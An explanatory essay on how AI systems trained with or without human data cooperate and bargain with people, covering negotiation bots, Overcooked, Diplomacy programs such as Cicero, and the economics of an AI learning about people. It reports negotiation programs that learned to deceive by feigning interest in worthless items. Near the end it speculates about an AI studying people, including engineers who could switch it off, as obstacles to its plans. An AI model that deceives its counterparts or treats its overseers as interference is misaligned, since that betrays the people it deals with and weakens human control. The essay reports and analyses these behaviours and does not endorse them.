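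A program that imitated these conversations wrote fluently but gave in too easily, so the researchers had it practise against another copy and rewarded it for the points it scored. When both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language. To prevent this, the researchers stopped the second copy from learning and regularly retrained the first on the human conversations. They also tried having the program plan ahead by simulating how a conversation might continue.

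The table shows average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Program | Its score against the imitator | Its score against people | People's score | Share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

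Practice and planning together raised the program's score against the imitator by more than half, but didn't raise its score against people. The program got better terms when people agreed to a deal, but they agreed less often. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

So the program had human data and still misjudged people. The imitator had learned how people respond to ordinary bargainers, and its training data probably included few who were as stubborn as the program became. Any AI that behaves in ways people rarely do could have the same trouble, however much human writing it was trained on. The participants also thought they were dealing with another person, and might have acted differently if they had known it was an AI.

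Lewis and colleagues also found that their programs had learned to deceive, though nobody had designed them to. A program would pretend to want an item that was worthless to it, then give the item up as a "compromise".

### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested cooperation with a simple version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for points they share. The researchers trained some programs with copies of themselves, some with a varied population of programs, and some with a model of a human player. The model was a small network that had learned from recordings of people playing together. The researchers had only about 16 usable recordings for each kitchen layout, and used half of them for this model.

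Sixty people then played with one of the three kinds of program. Those who played with the program trained on the human model scored significantly higher overall. That program did best in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, programs trained without human data usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction. People didn't follow that rule, so the program and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play program used only the top pot. It waited for its partner to take soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

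The advantage of human data was smaller with real people than in simulations. The researchers think this is because people learned to work with the programs, for instance by staying out of a corner that a program kept using. So when an AI doesn't understand people, they can do some of the learning instead. This is easy enough in a small kitchen, but people might never work out the conventions of a much more complicated system.

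### Forming alliances in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and a player can hardly win without help from others. One player's army can support another's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA, a Diplomacy-playing program, without any human games. In a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it easily beat top human players, scoring an average of 78% after a correction for luck. It did much worse in the seven-player game. Equal players would average 14.3%, but DORA averaged only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, a program based on human games. SearchBot did even worse against six copies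 of DORA, averaging 1.1%.

DORA's poor results don't seem to come only from peculiarities in how humans play. When the researchers trained DORA a second time from a different random start, each version scored only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. The two versions had learned by the same method and should have been about equally good, but they had apparently settled on different conventions. AIs that trained separately could therefore have trouble dealing with each other too.

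Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that a program trained first on human games still moved away from human play as self-play training went on. Language models could drift in the same way during post-training.

The researchers got better results by penalising the program throughout training whenever it strayed from human play. In simplified form, it tried to maximise

expected reward − λ × distance from human play

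where λ sets the size of the penalty. If a program always makes the same choice, its distance is −ln(p), where p is how often people make that choice. Suppose two plans are equally good, but people choose plan A 99% of the time and plan B 1% of the time. Always choosing A costs 0.01λ, and always choosing B costs 4.6λ, so even a tiny penalty makes the program follow the human convention. If B were worth 1 point more than A, the program would switch to B as long as λ was below about 0.22. The penalty can therefore settle ties in favour of human conventions without stopping the program from finding better moves.

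The resulting program, Diplodocus, assumed that other players would stay fairly close to human habits, but followed those habits less closely itself. The researchers entered two versions of it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. The two versions ranked first and third among the 43 players with at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA came 32nd with 13%. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to work with.

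Still, DORA's 13% was close to the 14.3% that an equal player would expect. Because it didn't share people's conventions, it didn't repeat the superhuman results it had against a single opponent. But it did about as well as the average participant without ever learning from a human game, and many of the participants were experienced.

Players talk a lot in the full game of Diplomacy. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which combined similar penalised self-play with a language model trained first on internet text, then on 12.9 million messages people had sent during games. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games against 82 people, sending and receiving an average of 292 messages per game. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents.

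Cicero shows that an AI can persuade people to make agreements with it even in a game where players expect betrayal. But the players weren't told they were facing an AI, and none of them seems to have guessed. They might have trusted it less if they had known.

### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers are trying to do without human data. David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for this in their 2025 paper, "Welcome to the Era of Experience". Silver helped create AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predict that AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from what happens when they act, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the supply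 of human data. Agents would keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years, and would use internal simulations to predict the results of their actions.

Silver thinks language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is more radical than the paper, because a system that learns mainly from experience can still start with human text. Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is using no pretraining and no human data. Sequoia hopes the system could rediscover science, mathematics and even language.

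If the Diplomacy and Hanabi results are any guide, an AI that learns without human data would develop a language, but probably not one that anybody speaks. Words for things like numbers might be fairly easy to translate, because people and the AI would be describing the same facts. Words like "promise" or "rude" would be harder, because they make sense only to someone who has dealt with people or read about them.

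Investors are taking the idea seriously. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Google Cloud will provide its computing. In September the company added four of Silver's former colleagues from Google DeepMind. Three of them had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that began by learning from human games and went on to beat top players of the video game StarCraft.

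Several other new companies that aim to go beyond today's language models may still use human data. For example, Jerry Tworek, the founder of Core Automation, mainly wants models to keep learning after their initial training. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind still expect major progress from language models. So AI built without human data is a serious possibility, but most of the industry isn't working on it.

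In *The Shape of the Ask*, the blogger rustj says other minds are a difficulty for Silver's plan. A program can practise Go millions of times in a simulator, but a simulator with realistic people would need information about people from somewhere.

### Learning to work with strangers

Researchers have found ways to reduce this difficulty without using human data. One is to train a program with partners that follow many different conventions, so that it learns to adjust. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested such a program with 25 people in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen. People scored higher with it than with an expert human partner, but this was only one kitchen, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

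Training with varied partners helps only if they vary in the ways people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a program playing a cooking game with a person who wants to make tomato soup. The program had trained with a range of partners, but all of them were trying to score points with onion soup. It ignored the person's actions and added onions, which made the soup worthless. The researchers recommend adding partners with different preferences, including ones that lower their score. But somebody has to think of those preferences, and people can tell which ones are plausible because they have experience with other people.

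Newer methods vary the environment as well. In 2019 Carroll and colleagues suggested that a program trained in many kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, and might then manage without human data. Zhang and Liang (2026) support this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, reporting that a single self-play program trained in many environments copes better with new people as well as new places. Their own method, which varies both partners and environments, outperformed the alternatives they tested. They could also tell from the program's internal state how skilled its partner was.

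In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a program to play a game with parts of it off limits, so that the program meets partners who play imperfectly. They report that it works well with people.

Programs can also base their conventions on something that everyone can see. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) reward programs for paying attention to the same prominent objects as their partners, which helps them cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Similarly, two people who lose each other in a city might both go to the most famous landmark. This approach works for conventions with a natural focus, such as where to meet, but it wouldn't help an AI guess the English word for an onion.

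Kitchens are also much simpler than most human dealings. Ten conventions with two options each give about 1,000 combinations, and a program could practise with a partner for each one. Thirty conventions give more than a billion combinations, but a program that learns to watch its partner and adapt might need only about 30 observations, one for each convention. A language, though, has tens of thousands of words, and an AI that had to learn each one by watching people would need so much contact with them that it would be learning from human data.

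### Understanding people as an investment

An AI trained without human data could therefore learn to deal with people after its main training, but it would need a reason to make the effort. A language model can make a worthwhile deal with a person without that extra effort, because it already understands people. Its developers trained it on human text mainly to make it useful, and it learned about people along with language, science and programming.

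Suppose another AI would have to spend K to learn enough about people to deal with them. It expects to make N deals, and each would save it s compared with its next best option, such as using a machine. Learning about people pays only when

N × s > K

If K is 1,000 and each deal saves 2, the AI needs more than 500 deals to come out ahead. If it expects only 200, it would gain 400 from them but lose 600 overall, so it won't deal with people. A language model with the same 200 opportunities would gain the whole 400. How developers train an AI could therefore determine whether it deals with people, even if people have the same things to offer.

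The AI also has to judge whether people are worth understanding before it understands them. It might overlook them, much as Grace thinks people overlook what ants could do. But it could first take a quick look, perhaps by giving a few people a small task. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that people are useful, and that if they are, it would make 1,500 deals and gain 3,000, or 2,000 after subtracting K. A quick look is then worth up to 5% of 2,000, or 100. So even an AI that expected little from people would look if it could do so with little effort.

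Language models will keep their advantage in dealing with people only as long as developers keep building them from human text. Each new model has to learn about people again, and this takes developers no extra work only because human text is still a good way to teach models everything else. If Silver is right that models will eventually learn better from experience, developers will have to decide whether to teach them about people as a goal in itself.

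### How much would it cost to learn about people later?

The main reply is that K would be small. Developers could leave human text out of an AI's training, but the text would still exist, and an AI that was good at learning could presumably read it later. The experiments also suggest that a little human data can help a lot in a narrow task. Carroll and colleagues improved their program with a handful of recorded games. Lewis and colleagues paid people 15 cents per negotiation, with a 5-cent bonus for top scores, for a total of at most about $2,300.

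Practising with real people is slower than self-play but not necessarily expensive. A million five-minute negotiations would take people about 83,000 hours. At $20 an hour, this would cost $1.7 million, less than 0.2% of what Ineffable raised in April. An AI could also use an existing language model as an interpreter. It would have to learn to express its goals in a form the language model could use, but it wouldn't have to learn everything about people itself.

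Many AIs would also meet people whether or not they planned to. If a system that learns from experience deals with customers who complain, suppliers who deliver late and engineers who can switch it off, it will learn about them. A company that sells AI to people would pay for this learning anyway, because nobody would buy an assistant they couldn't talk to. So the investment argument applies mainly to AIs that people don't use directly, such as a system that designs chips or one that other AIs build for their own purposes.

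An AI might also study people because they could interfere with its plans, and it would want to predict what they would do. It could then use the same knowledge to trade with them, but knowledge acquired for defence might be the wrong kind for trade, like an exterminator's knowledge of ants.

Learning about people can be easy and still not be worthwhile. As AI becomes more capable, it should learn about people faster, which lowers K. But it should also get better at building machines to do what people do, which lowers s and may reduce N. If K falls from 1,000 to 10 while the total gain from dealing with people falls from 3,000 to 5, the AI will no longer have enough reason to learn about people, even though doing so has become much easier.

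It could therefore matter when an AI first deals with people. An AI that meets people while it still needs their work has a good reason to learn how to deal with them, and will probably keep some of that knowledge. One that trains alone until it can do everything itself may never have such a reason. A language model that could do everything itself might still make a deal of little value to it, because it would already know how.
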